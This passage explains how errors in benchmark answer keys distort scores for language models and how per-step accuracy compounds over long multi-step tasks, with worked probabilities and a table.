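The impossible River Crossing puzzles are an extreme case of a wrong answer key. Yang and colleagues found two ambiguous questions in bAbI. In one, Bill and Mary pass a football back and forth, and then Bill gives Mary the apple. The question is what Bill gave to Mary. The key has "football", but their system's answer, "apple", is just as correct. They also found 16 errors in CLUTRR, a synthetic test about family relationships. Nine of these came from the program that wrote the stories, which had put the wrong person's name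 in a sentence.

Errors in an answer key cause correct answers to be marked wrong. They can also hide real failures, because researchers who know that a few percent of the labels are wrong may blame the key for all of a strong model's remaining mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by revising questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. The best models of the time still failed some simple questions in these "platinum" benchmarks, including elementary mathematics word problems.

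Errors in the answer key matter most when scores are near 100 percent. Suppose 2 percent of the key's answers are wrong and a model never matches a wrong one by chance. A model with a true accuracy of 99 percent then scores 97.0 percent, and one with 99.9 percent scores 97.9, although it makes only a tenth as many mistakes. Both still pass at 95 percent, but the wrong answers in the key make it hard to tell which model is reliable enough for a harder job.

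### When 95 percent is too low

A model that passes a bAbI task may get one question in 20 wrong. For a single question, that may be acceptable. But if a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.95, every step has to be right, and the errors are independent, then the chance of finishing correctly is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

| Accuracy per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
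| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

To finish a 20-step task 95 percent of the time, a model needs about 99.74 percent accuracy per step. To finish a million-step task equally often, it can make only about one mistake in 20 million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* notes that an error rate of one in 1,000, which would look excellent on an ordinary benchmark, makes failure almost certain on a task with many thousands of steps.

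Assuming that errors at each step are independent can make the estimate too pessimistic. A model could fail every step of 5 percent of jobs, perhaps because it misunderstands them, and get every step of the other jobs right. Its accuracy per step would still be 95 percent, but it would finish 95 percent of 20-step jobs instead of 36 percent. Real models are probably somewhere between these two cases.

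The calculation also assumes that no mistakes are corrected. Lawsen objects to such arguments because models can notice their own limits and adapt. If a model or a checking program caught and corrected nine errors out of ten, the error rate per step would fall from 5 to 0.5 percent, and the chance of completing 20 steps would rise from 36 to 90 percent. But accuracy on short questions may overstate accuracy late in a long job, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's earlier mistakes on larger puzzles suggest.

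Demonstrating such high reliability takes a large test. A model with an error rate of one in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of answering all of 3,000 questions correctly (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on that many questions is reasonable evidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000. Showing an error rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 correct answers in a row. Hand-cleaned benchmarks rarely have that many questions, so a program would have to generate the test, and the answer key must contain fewer errors than the model makes.
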